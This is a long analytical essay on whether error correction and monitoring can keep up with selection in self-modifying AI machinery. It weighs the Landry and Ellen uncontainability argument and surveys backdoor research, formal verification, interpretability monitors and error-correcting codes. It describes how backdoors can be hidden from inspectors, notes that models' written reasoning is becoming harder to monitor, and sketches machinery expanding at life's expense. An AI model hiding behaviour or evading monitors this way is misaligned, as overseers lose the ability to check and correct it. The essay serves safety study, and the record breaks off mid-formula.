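# Whether error correction and monitoring can outpace selection in self-modifying machine systems

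## The claim that correction cannot keep up, and who makes it

A self-modifying machine system consists of software and hardware that changes its own code and, in the strong case, also makes and replaces its own parts without people. Such a system drifts as memory cells flip, retraining alters models in unplanned ways, and new batches of parts behave a little differently from earlier ones. The system can counter the drift by checking its parts and their effects and correcting errors. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this correction can keep ahead of the drift for as long as the system runs. The philosopher Forrest Landry and the AI safety organiser Remmelt Ellen hold that it cannot, and that the parts that survive and spread will eventually be those that serve the machinery's own upkeep, to the detriment of all life. Their critics see no reason why a more capable system should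 do worse than engineers, who already keep error rates very low with methods such as backups and error-correcting codes.

In a hypothetical industry with no people, robots dig quartzite, refineries turn it into silicon, and plants etch the silicon into chips. The chips go into servers and more robots, and the models on those servers run the whole chain, retrain on each day's sensor data and design next year's chips. One retrained scheduler then happens to favour a cleaning solvent that makes the etching machines last longer but also seeps into the groundwater. Nothing in the plant breaks. Output rises, and as the plant turns out more servers, it also turns out more copies of the scheduler. The dispute is about whether something in the system would detect the contamination and act before the new scheduler was everywhere.

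People still run the mines and the chip plants, but AI methods already contribute to some hardware work. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey, lists chip layout, writing circuit code and hardware repair as examples. It adds that better efficiency or performance does not show that a design has kept its security properties.

### The machinery and its control loop

Landry worked out the argument, and Ellen has done much of the explaining. Ellen posts as Remmelt and coordinates research on stopping or pausing AI at AI Safety Camp, a programme of short team research projects. Their argument is about self-sufficient learning machinery, not a chatbot or a single very clever program. This is how Ellen redefines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *The Control Problem* (2023), though the term usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The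 machinery is self-sufficient if it needs nothing further from humans, or from any living thing related to them, to run and maintain its components, which over time means making them too. It learns if it keeps adjusting how its components are set up, based on results it tracks across many fields. "Machinery" means connected components of hard artificial material, stable at the temperatures and pressures people live in. A component is any part, code or hardware, that the system can copy, replace or connect in a new way.

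Ellen prefers "machinery" to "machine" because it is hard to say where one machine ends when parts can be swapped and code copied freely. By this definition, a corporation that had automated its entire production chain would count as AGI, but a brilliant model that still depended on human electricians would not. In *Limits to Control*, Ellen (2025) sets a very low standard for safety, requiring only that the conditions the machinery creates stay within the range in which humans can survive.

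The machinery has to steer itself to stay in that range, and Ellen describes this steering as a five-step control loop. Sensors detect events inside and outside the hardware. The system uses their readings to model its surroundings, simulates how effects will spread, and compares those effects with reference values for human safety. It then corrects by sending signals to whatever can act on the world. For the solvent, the loop needs a groundwater sensor or some other reading that reveals the leak, a model that connects groundwater to people, a simulation that runs long enough for the solvent to reach a well, a reference value for that solvent, and a valve.

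Ellen sees limits at every step and thinks that the gaps multiply. If each of the five steps properly handled 99 per cent of the effects that matter, and the misses were independent, one pass through all five would handle about 95 per cent. But the loop repeats, so sensors that miss a leak on Monday may detect it on Tuesday. The compounding therefore matters most when the system misses the same thing every time, for instance because it has no reference value for that solvent.

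Ellen also holds that every method of alignment, or getting an AI to pursue what people want, has to run as a control loop, so any limit on control also limits alignment. A commenter under the essay objected that a system would involve no such loop if it received a fully formal goal in advance and acted on it once. Ellen answered that machinery acting in the world must keep checking its model against the world, or the two will diverge. This seems right for machinery that runs mines and factories over centuries, but it does not establish how good the checking has to be.

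Landry had gone through similar steps in a March 2023 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 181*). He relied on Rice's theorem, the result in computer science that no general procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. He illustrated this with a message from an alien civilisation, saying that no scanner could correctly sort all possible messages into safe and unsafe.

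Rice's theorem is about procedures that must work on *every* program, so it doesn't apply to an engineer who writes only programs that a checker can handle. Roman Yen, who wrote a lay summary of Landry's dialogue *No People as Pets* under the title *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, grants this. But Yen argues that nobody can hold an AGI to writing only such programs, because an AGI, as Yen defines it, has no limits on the decisions it makes. A reader replied that there is no strong reason to build an AI like that. At that point the disagreement is mostly about whether people can restrict what a self-modifying system writes, rather than about Rice's theorem.

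### What selection needs

Landry and Ellen think selection makes upkeep harder than it would be if parts only went wrong at random. Selection is the process by which variants that persist or get copied more become more common, whether or not anyone intends it. A variant is a component that differs from its predecessor, whether through damage, learning or manufacture.

Selection requires three conditions: components must vary, their differences must carry over when the system keeps or copies them (retention), and those differences must affect how long a component lasts or how many copies it leaves. Programmers can create these conditions on a desktop computer. *Evolving AI* (2026) mentions Avida and Tierra, simulations in which pieces of code compete for a resource or at a task, mutate at random and reproduce, and says that an evolution simulation needs only these three processes.

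A variant needs only a slight advantage to spread. If one controller in a thousand carries a variant that leaves 5 per cent more copies than the others at each round of replacement, and nothing stops it, that variant makes up half of all controllers after about 142 rounds. It cannot spread without retention, for example if the plant erases it each night by reloading every controller from one master copy.

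Landry and Ellen use "variation" broadly. Will Petillo, who summarised their argument, includes bits flipped by cosmic rays, code that the system learns from its inputs, changes in how it assembles hardware, and old parts connected in new ways. Ellen's favourite example of the last kind is *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, so that a cat eats the rat and the parasite moves on. The parasite controls the behaviour of a far more capable animal. Ellen admits that the analogy is flawed, because a variant inside the machinery need not harm its host, but thinks this makes matters worse. The variant may well help the machinery grow, in which case the restraints that humans built in hold the host back, and selection works against them.

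A common reply is that evolution is a slow, stupid optimiser and that a clever system would use a better one. In *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?*, Ellen accepts this description but denies that it helps, because evolution is a physical process that nobody can replace. In *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control*, Ellen (2025) adds that a control algorithm works only through the system's digital processing, whereas evolution works through all the physical interactions between the components and their surroundings. This correctly describes where selection can act but says little about how strongly it acts, and whether control can keep up depends on the relative strength of the two.

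Ellen expects selection to push self-sustaining machinery towards the conditions its parts need, which are lethal to humans, and calls this substrate-needs convergence. Making silicon takes heat above 1,400 °C and chips compute best when very cold, while human bodies always need something near room temperature. Substrate-needs convergence doesn't require planning, unlike the better-known instrumental convergence, in which an AI plans to gather resources because they help with nearly any goal.

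### Petillo's nine steps

The most usable statement of the whole argument comes from Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*. Ellen helped to edit it for accuracy, and Petillo took no side on whether the argument is true. It concerns an artificial superintelligence (ASI), which here means an AI able to maintain itself and to shape the course of world events. In paraphrase, the steps run:

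1. No system can sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its whole environment.
2. Machinery that modifies itself, through repair, upgrades or replication, has effects that even an ASI cannot foresee.
3. Among those effects, some newly learned or newly built subsystems will act in more growth-oriented ways than the ASI intended.
4. Selection favours those subsystems over ones that serve the original goals.
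5. The control that the ASI would need in order to protect the original goals is "strictly greater than" the most that any system can have.
6. Over time, subsystems whose goals best serve their own needs replace the rest.
7. Silicon machines and carbon-based life have incompatible physical needs.
8. Self-sustaining artificial systems outcompete living ones.
9. So the ASI ends up expanding, and destroys all biological life as a side effect, whatever values it began with.

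Step 5 is the control inequality. Suppose it is false and the system has all the control it needs. Growth-oriented variants still arise and still have an advantage, but the system removes them before they take over, so step 6 fails. Steps 7 and 8 could still be true as remarks about chemistry and competition. A chip plant can be deadly inside and stand next to a town for decades. But without step 6, selection does not push the plant to expand over the town, so step 9 does not follow. When a reader pressed the point, Petillo accepted that if step 5 is false, the rest of the argument fails, including its conclusion.

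Step 5 also doesn't follow from the earlier steps. They establish that control is always incomplete, but incomplete control is often enough. A thermostat can hold a room at twenty degrees without tracking the air molecules in it. To argue that incomplete control is insufficient here, proponents draw on chaos, in which tiny errors grow into large ones, and on Ashby's law, under which a regulator needs enough distinct responses to match the disturbances that matter. Petillo describes the gap as one of kind, so that more sensors or processors would not close it, but leaves the proof to others.

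One reader asked for a link to that proof. Ellen replied at length about how much patience the premises require, but gave no link. Another reader thought that only an incompetent superintelligence, one that devoted too little of its capacity to watching for such effects, would fail in this way. Petillo answered that the task is impossible in principle, so devoting more capacity to it would not help, which repeats step 5. The essay also compares an ASI to the human immune system, which suppresses most would-be cancers but misses a few. Petillo asks whether an ASI would do better, because it is intelligent, or worse, because it is so large and complex. Step 5 needs an answer to that question, but Petillo sets it aside as a matter of likelihood.

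### No guarantee, or certain disaster

Ellen distinguishes two claims of very different strength. Let P(t) be the chance that the machinery has killed everyone by year t, and let X be the highest chance that people would tolerate. Uncontainability means that nobody can, by any method, soundly guarantee that P(t) stays below X. Convergence means that P(t) tends to 1 as t grows.

Convergence implies uncontainability, since no one can soundly prove a bound that is false. But uncontainability does not imply convergence, because machinery might run harmlessly forever even if no one could have proved beforehand that it would. Ellen invokes the precautionary principle to argue that uncontainability alone is reason enough never to go near building AGI. That is a judgement about which risks to take, and a person could accept that AGI is uncontainable and still reject the policy.

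Over unlimited time, any constant yearly risk p above zero makes convergence all but certain, because P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^t tends to 1. The size of the risk and its trend still matter. Ellen's *Limits to Control* defines the long term as perpetuity in theory and hundreds of years in practice, and Landry has put the time to extinction at under 500 years. Over 500 years, a yearly risk of one in a thousand adds up to about 39 per cent, and a yearly risk of one in a million to about 0.05 per cent. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year because the system gets better at catching its own faults, the total never reaches 2 per cent, even in perpetuity. Landry and Ellen expect the risk to rise instead, as undetected variants accumulate. They may be right, but they need to supply rates to support that claim.

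Landry told Rutt that AGI is guaranteed not to align with the interests of humans or any other life. Yampolskiy (2022) argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that advanced AI cannot be *fully* controlled, which is close to the weaker claim. The closest published argument to the stronger claim is Dan Hendrycks's, that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. Boudry and Friederich examine that argument in *The Selfish Machine?*, a philosophy journal article. Ellen wants to extend it from competing agents to the components inside them.

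### Where the argument stands

The claim appears almost entirely in forum posts, podcasts and essays on Landry's own website. Landry wrote one of those essays after a physicist insisted that good enough error-correcting code would solve everything. By 2023, Ellen had counted more than ten attempts to summarise Landry's case, and Ellen restated it in July 2025 in *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'*. Readers have kept asking for the derivation. One commenter under the LessWrong copy of *The Control Problem* asked where the promised logical necessity was, and Ellen answered that the argument concerned physical effects that the machinery fails to track, rather than the machinery's plans.

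The sharpest exchange took place in October 2024 under *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a post about a sit-in by Stop AI, a protest group that Ellen helps organise. Proponents use the argument to call for a halt to building such systems, and the group had put the chance of extinction above 99 per cent. Thomas Kwa respected the protest but disliked that number. Kwa had skimmed a 134-page version of Landry's book *An Immanent Metaphysics* and could not make sense of it. Kwa found about fifty pages of Landry's articles reasonably coherent, but oddly worded and far too confident. Kwa asked people to stop taking the word "proof" at face value until they had seen something more solid, and cited the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thought scientists would probably regard the writing as crankery.

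Ellen protested that Christiano had misread a statement of the conclusion and dismissed the project on that basis. Ellen also denied claiming a *mathematical* proof, saying that Landry's reasoning is formal but uses his own analytical notation, and that the pair had switched to the phrase "formal reasoning" because readers took "proof" to mean mathematics. One reader's skim doesn't refute the argument, but its central step still lacks an outside check, and the people who say the step is certain have the burden of supplying one.

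Kwa also raised a substantive objection. Semiconductor factories have many failures, but these don't build up until everyone in the building is dead, because people and automated systems notice and fix them. In one of the better arguments in the thread, Ellen replied that factories stay tolerable for humans partly because they need humans. Workers fall ill, quit or refuse to come in, and a plant that poisons its suppliers runs out of supplies. Machinery that maintains itself loses that check, leaving deliberate control as the only safeguard. The reply shows that today's factories are weaker evidence for the critics than they look, but not that deliberate control would fail.

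In 2024, the researcher Anders Sandberg began trying to put the reasoning into ordinary mathematics, after needing eight hours of conversation to understand the model clearly. The project page, *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, states that no theorem in mathematical notation yet proves uncontainability from sound premises, and promises at least one draft paper by April 2025. "Hashiness" is the degree to which a function mixes up its input. In a cryptographic hash, changing one bit of the input scrambles the whole output, and nobody knows a shortcut for predicting the result. Sandberg proposed using simple binary functions of varying complexity and hashiness to represent the AGI and the system meant to keep it aligned, then studying when that system can hold the AGI to a desired output. The plan covered only uncontainability and left convergence for later.

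Kwa, who had read the research proposal, expected a respectable theorem whose premises would be too strong for anyone to learn much from it about real AI. Its relevance to real AI does depend heavily on how hash-like real machines are, since engineers work to make machines predictable.

*AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* (2025) describes the team's work as of the end of April as a "first, exploratory step". The team was still asking whether the resources needed for control grow linearly, exponentially or in sudden jumps as the controlled system changes. Step 5 presupposes an answer to that question. If those resources grew only in proportion to the size of the machinery, a system could supply what its own supervision needed as it expanded.

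In June 2025 Landry, Sandberg, Yampolskiy and others met for three days in Louisville, Kentucky. The reading list in HΩ's *Limits to Control Workshop* describes a paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron as forthcoming. The paper does not seem to have come out by early December 2026. Searches of the preprint server arXiv turn up nothing by Landry and Sandberg, and in November 2026 the LessWrong page for the *Limits to Control Workshop* still had a placeholder for the proceedings.

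Other people have done formal work on related questions. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines when an agent that rewrites itself to raise its own utility can still learn reliably from data. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) is closer to Landry's worry, and concludes that controlling an agent's current behaviour is not enough if the agent can alter the learner on which later corrections depend. It proposes using architecture, runtime interlocks and audits to stop the agent from ever optimising away its capacity to be changed, but Landry and Ellen say this sort of safeguard cannot last.

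## What counts as an error, from a flipped bit to a harmful effect

An error is a departure from a reference that shows what the correct state would have been. For a stored file, the reference is another copy, while for a factory that pollutes a river, it is something vaguer, such as the health of the people downstream. In *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, Ellen suggests that people who trust error correction are thinking of cases like the file. Ellen then moves from stored data to a fixed program, a trained neural network and finally the whole industry that a self-sustaining AI would need, and argues that "error" gets harder to define at each step.

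### Stored data, and changes made on purpose

Suppose a cosmic ray flips one bit in the memory of a chip plant's controller. If the plant keeps redundant copies, a machine can find the flip by comparing them, without understanding what the controller does. A false alarm does almost no harm, because the plant just reloads a file that was already fine. Ellen agrees that these errors are easy to correct. A commenter under the post went further, arguing that computers already copy software perfectly an enormous number of times a day, so neither cosmic rays nor worn-out hardware will make it evolve. The commenter said the same of a model's weights (the numbers that training sets).

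The commenter seems right about corruption, which is an unintended departure from a stored reference copy. But the system also changes deliberately through learning, and no earlier copy shows what is correct for those changes. When the scheduler that favours the harmful solvent came out of retraining, every bit was as the training process had written it, and every copy in the plant matched the master. Comparing it with last week's scheduler would show many differences, nearly all of them wanted. The plant could restore last week's version, but it would lose everything else the scheduler had learned since.

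Corruption can also come to look like a learned change. If a bit flips during retraining and the plant saves the result as its new master copy, the flip becomes part of the reference, and later comparisons will preserve it. Selection acts on both kinds of change in the same way. A very low rate of memory errors is good evidence about corruption but weak evidence about learned change, on which Landry and Ellen's argument mostly depends.

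### Fixed programs with the wrong output

A program can match its master copy exactly and still produce the wrong output. Ellen's example is a program that writes text, with a list of forbidden words as its reference. The list contains "kill", but "kill bill" might refer to the film, to blocking legislation or to the death of a man called Bill. A machine can easily check for the word, but whether its use is an error depends on the context, and there are far too many contexts to list. A single false alarm does little harm because it only blocks a harmless sentence, but people will soon stop using a filter that does this all day.

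Programmers have a similar problem with logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule that its developers took for granted. Fuzzing, a common testing method, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and checks for crashes. A crash is an error in any program, so fuzzing needs no further reference. But it can miss a bug that makes a web shop apply the same discount twice, because the program doesn't crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes four ways of using language models to look for such bugs, of which the simplest worked best. Machines can therefore check some unwritten rules, though the reference is partly a model's guess about what the developers meant.

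### Rice's theorem and programs that come with proofs

Landry relied on Rice's theorem, which rules out a behaviour checker that works on every program. The theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its text, that some programs have and others lack. It applies to "ever opens the drain valve", for example, but not to "has fewer than a thousand lines", which is easy to check.

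Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program ever opens the valve. Take any program Q that has no access to the valve, and write a new program that runs Q and then opens the valve. The new program opens the valve if and only if Q finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether Q ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

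*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrián and colleagues, 2021) uses a computability argument of this sort to conclude that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible. The paper assumes that the superintelligence's program includes every program a universal computer can run, on input that may be as complex as the state of the world. A designer who can limit what the system runs doesn't have to grant that assumption. The result also depends on having no time limit. An engineer can find out whether a program opens the valve in its first hour on a given input by running it for an hour with the valve disconnected.

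A designer can limit the system to checkable programs by requiring each new one to come with a proof that it never opens the valve, and running only those whose proofs pass. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one is mechanical. The checker confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by an allowed rule, and it always finishes. By Rice's theorem, a checker that always gives an answer and never admits an unsafe program must reject some safe ones. After such a false alarm, the system goes without a useful program unless someone rewrites it into a form they can prove safe.

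AI is quickly reducing the effort that formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the details. The researchers converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail. The proofs total about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

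A proof, however, covers only what its specification states. In *The proof is in the spec*, a blog post from a company that sells formal verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. Memory faults are fairly easy to specify because they look much the same in every program. "Does not contaminate the groundwater" becomes a statement about the scheduler's code only once someone adds a model of the drains, the solvent and the soil, and the proof is then only as good as that model. The lack of such a specification is therefore a bigger obstacle to checking the scheduler than undecidability is.

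Another of Ellen's objections to designing for predictability is that constraints that keep a system's behaviour within known bounds limit how well it can adapt to a messy world. Ellen thinks a system bound tightly enough would arguably never become fully autonomous. There is probably some trade-off, but Ellen does not show where it begins to matter. It can't be severe everywhere, since a software library works just as well after someone has proved that it won't crash.

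### Hidden behaviour in trained networks

Engineers rarely have a full specification for a trained network, because they use training where they can't write the rules down. They can compare the network with its stored weights to confirm that it hasn't changed since training, and run it on test examples to measure its average performance. A network can pass both checks and still misbehave on a rare input. Ellen compares such a network to a Manchurian candidate, a sleeper agent who behaves normally until triggered, and calls this kind of hidden misalignment "computationally intractable to detect".

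*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest support for this. It describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company hides a backdoor in the model, a mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get the answer they want. A customer who buys the company's help changes a few of the least significant digits of the requested amount, and the model approves the loan. The bank's accuracy tests don't detect the backdoor, because ordinary applications almost never contain the right digits.

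One such backdoor uses digital signatures, strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The company adds a part to the network that checks the input for a valid signature and changes the answer if it finds one. This works for any model. If nobody can forge the signatures, nobody who only queries the network can find an input on which it differs from the clean version. Someone who examines the network's internals might still notice the added part.

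Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to plant a backdoor that an inspector has no efficient way to detect, even with all the weights and all the training data. The company runs a standard training method, Random Fourier Features, honestly and on the real data, but tampers with the random numbers that the method starts from. The proof assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard to solve. That assumption rests on the hardness of lattice problems, the basis of much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. A similar result for networks with a single hidden layer rests on the hardness of Sparse PCA, roughly the problem of finding a faint pattern in only a few of many noisy variables. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) has since shown how to build backdoors in a class of deep networks so that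 even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not reliably detect them.

So a skilled adversary can hide behaviour in a network where no practical test will find it. But the variants in Ellen's argument come from learning and selection, not from a cryptographer with a secret key, and it is much less clear that ordinary learning hides behaviour this well. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives some reason to think the difference matters. Kaneko considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on some of the examples. If a model can learn the trigger rule from those examples, so can a defender who has the model's weights, knows the training method and holds as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The defender runs the same training again. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn, the attacker can't install it this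 way either. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and stayed out of the defender's reach.

Labelled examples are hard to get. Defenders usually obtain examples of a trigger from deliberate attempts to break the model or from an investigation after something has gone wrong, so in the solvent case they might have none until a well has been poisoned. Kaneko's result is also about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a network has one. False alarms are expensive by this point, since a plant may have to retrain or discard a network that has no trigger.

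### Removing a fault without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that some undetectable faults can still be corrected. This is an exception to Ellen's basic principle that control requires both detection and correction. They compare their approach to handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there were none.

Their simplest example is a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n (so results wrap around, as on a clock) but gives a wrong answer for a random, unknown 15 per cent of inputs. To compute x + y, you pick a random number u, use P to work out x + u and y − u, and then use P again to add the two results, so that u cancels. With n = 100, x = 37, y = 45 and u = 81, the intermediate results are 18 and 64, which add up to 82, the correct answer.

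Each of the three calls to P goes wrong about 15 per cent of the time, so all three are right about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³). That is worse than calling P directly on an average input. But if P is wrong on 37 + 45, calling it again always gives the same wrong answer, whereas each new u gives another chance of a right one. When n is large, repeating the procedure and taking the majority answer makes errors extremely rare on every input, including those on which P always fails, without identifying where P is wrong.

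Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to machine-learning models whose correct answers have a suitable structure. If the correct answers lie close to a linear function, for example, their method cleans up the model's answer to any single question with a number of queries that doesn't grow with the number of input variables. They have similar results for polynomials and for a class that includes shallow decision trees. The defender needs a model that is accurate on average, which a few random samples can confirm, and must also assume that the correct answers have the required structure. Some structure is necessary, because without it the defender gains nothing over training a new model from scratch.

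Ellen's principle is therefore too strong as it stands. A plant that reloads every controller from a master copy each night also removes faults without looking for them, and here the only burden is the routine itself, because there are no false alarms. In their earlier work, Goldwasser and colleagues discuss another option, which is to verify that training ran correctly and to control where its random numbers come from. A system that trained its own parts could do this more easily than a bank that had hired an outside company to do the training.

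None of these methods would deal with the solvent. The 2024 work guarantees that the cleaned model will be essentially the same as one from a source the defender already trusts, such as the defender's own honest training. This defeats an adversary who has chosen one accurate model out of many for bad reasons. But the plant's own honest training produced the scheduler that favours the solvent, so a cleaned scheduler could favour it too. Someone or something still has to notice the harm from a learned change of this kind, so Ellen's principle holds after all.

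### What people can read inside a model

Undetectability proofs concern the worst case, and in practice researchers can learn a good deal by looking inside a network. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain fully how networks work by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on 3 December that the team had moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change by December 2025, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic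 Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

The "J++ lens", one such tool, reads out which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers, between the input and the answer. A model asked to name the capital of the country where a certain river ends might represent the country at those layers without ever writing it down. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved an earlier lens mainly by discarding the noisy data that had made its readings less clear, and found that the new one detects such intermediate steps more reliably. They present this as an early result.

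Developers need these tools more than they did a year ago, because a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Reading a model's internals helps most when the model represents the thing that matters, such as a plan to get round a restriction. The solvent scheduler may have no such plan. Even a perfect reading might show only a correct association between this solvent and longer-lasting machines. If the scheduler has never learned anything about wells, its internals contain no representation of them.

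### Harm from a whole industry

In Ellen's last case, the harm comes from the mines, refineries, power stations and data centres working together, though every component may have passed its own checks. Ellen thinks it is unclear what anyone should control for at this scale, and calls notions such as "survival" leaky abstractions.

That is a fair description of a goal like human flourishing. But Ellen's own standard of safety requires only conditions that humans can survive. People can specify many of these conditions, including air temperature, oxygen levels and the concentrations of known poisons in drinking water, and a machine with the right sensors can check them. It can't check for a poison that nobody has listed. And if it correctly detects solvent in a well, the reading doesn't show which of the thousands of changes made that month put it there. The machine still has a reference to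 check against, but a much weaker one than it has for a flipped bit.

False alarms, on the other hand, have become a serious problem. Suppose the industry makes a million learned changes a year, of which 100 are harmful, and that a check catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will catch 99 harmful changes and raise 9,999 false alarms, about 27 a day. If each alarm means reloading a file, the false alarms will hardly matter. If each one stops a production line, the check will reduce output more than most faults would. Ellen compares built-in correction of this sort to a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria. The industry could make the check less sensitive until the number of false alarms was tolerable, but it would then miss more of the 100 harmful changes.

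## Redundancy and error-correcting codes

Ellen accepts that a machine can correct a flipped bit, and the mathematics behind this is strong. Enough unreliable parts, combined in the right way, can form a system that almost never fails, as long as the parts fail independently of one another, which they often don't in real machines.

### Voting among copies

Suppose a plant stores one exabyte of software and records, which is 8 × 10¹⁸ bits, and each bit of each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between one repair and the next. A single copy would pick up about 8 trillion wrong bits per repair cycle. If the plant keeps three copies and takes the majority value of each bit, the result is wrong only where at least two copies have flipped in the same place. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹², for each bit, which leaves about 24 million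 wrong bits in the whole store. With five copies, at least three must flip in the same place, and there are ten possible sets of three. With seven, at least four must flip, and there are 35 possible sets of four.

| Copies | Flips needed in the same place | Wrong bits per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 trillion |
| 3 | 2 | 24 million |
| 5 | 3 | 80 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.0003 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.000000001 |

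If the plant repairs its copies once a day, a wrong bit goes uncorrected about once in ten years with seven copies and about once in 2.7 million years with nine. Each extra pair of copies cuts the error rate by a factor of hundreds of thousands, though never to zero. This is what critics mean when they say engineers can hold the rate of uncorrected change as low as anyone likes.

Real storage can have a much lower error rate than one flip in a million. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) describes a six-month study from 2007 at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. Of about 97 petabytes written across 3,000 machines, 128 megabytes were permanently corrupted, or roughly one part in a billion. The study detected 500 errors, all on 100 of the machines. If those errors account for the lost data, each destroyed about a quarter of a megabyte, so the damage was clustered, and a plant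 would gain little from seven copies all kept on the same bad disk.

### Repair on a schedule

The figures in the table hold only if the repairs happen on time. Gács (1986) pointed out, in work on reliable computation, that stored information decays and needs active maintenance. If the plant never repaired anything, about 43 per cent of the bits in every copy would be wrong after a million cycles, and at 50 per cent a copy is no better than random bits. If the plant repairs a tenth as often, each bit's chance of flipping between repairs rises to one in 100,000, and seven copies leave about 3 wrong bits per cycle instead of 0.0003.

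These repairs need no fault detection. The plant can write the majority value back over every copy on a schedule, just as it can reload its controllers each night. Suppose its controllers hold 10¹³ bits in total and ten of those bits flip each day. Without reloading, about 3,650 bits would be wrong after a year. With nightly reloading, no more than about ten would be wrong at any time, and a flipped bit that happened to help a controller spread would have at most a day to do so before the next reload corrected it.

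If the master copy used for scheduled restoration is wrong, the plant installs the error everywhere in a single night, so the master needs its own protection by voting or by codes. Reloading also erases recent learning, and it doesn't repair a memory cell that is stuck at 0, which will still read 0 after the plant writes a 1 to it.

### Getting more from less storage

Copying a whole file many times is a wasteful way to protect it. In 1950 the mathematician Richard Hamming published a code that protects four bits of data with only three extra bits. It puts the data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit word and the check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. Each check bit makes the number of 1s in its group even:

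- Check bit 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check bit 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check bit 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The data 1011 becomes the word 0110011. If the sixth bit flips, the word becomes 0110001. Group 1 still has an even number of 1s, but groups 2 and 4 now have an odd number. Adding 2 and 4 gives 6, the position of the flipped bit, so the machine flips it back. When a single bit flips, the numbers of the groups with an odd number of 1s always add up to its position, even if it is a check bit.

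Longer words need proportionally fewer check bits. Seven are enough to correct a single flipped bit in 64 bits of data, and adding one more lets the machine detect that two bits have flipped, though not which two. Server memory commonly uses this scheme, which takes 12.5% more storage than the data alone. In the exabyte example, about 320 million words per cycle would have two flips, which the machine would detect and could replace from a second copy. About 7,500 words would have three flips, and the machine would process many of those as single flips and change the wrong bit.

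How much this matters depends on whether bits flip one at a time. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports more than three million hours of simulated faults in a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip on which most AI runs. Single flips were a minority of the resulting bit-flip errors. A code that can correct only single flips would fail to correct much of this damage.

Claude Shannon had already worked out in 1948 how well the best possible code could do. He considered a noisy channel, such as a telephone line or a disk that somebody writes now and reads later. If each bit flips independently with chance p, the channel's capacity, in bits of data for each bit sent, is

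C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Shannon proved that codes can make the chance of error arbitrarily small at any rate below a channel's capacity, but not at rates above it. Repeating each bit more times lowers the error but also lowers the rate, whereas a good code can lower the error at a fixed rate by using longer blocks.

For a flip chance of one in a million, the capacity is about 0.99998. In principle, a plant could protect its exabyte with little more than 21 terabytes of check bits, whereas keeping seven copies would take six extra exabytes. Shannon's proof showed that such codes exist but gave no practical way to build them, and engineers spent decades getting close to the limit. The proof also assumes that the machines that encode and decode the data never make mistakes.

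### Computing with unreliable parts

That assumption is a problem for a plant that makes its own chips, because the voting circuit can fail too. John von Neumann (1952) addressed this problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956. He treated error as an essential part of how a machine works, as important to its design as the intended logic.

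Let η be the chance that each of three incoming signals is wrong, and ε the chance that the voter itself gives the wrong output. At least two of the three signals are wrong with chance 3η² − 2η³, so the voter's output is wrong with chance

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

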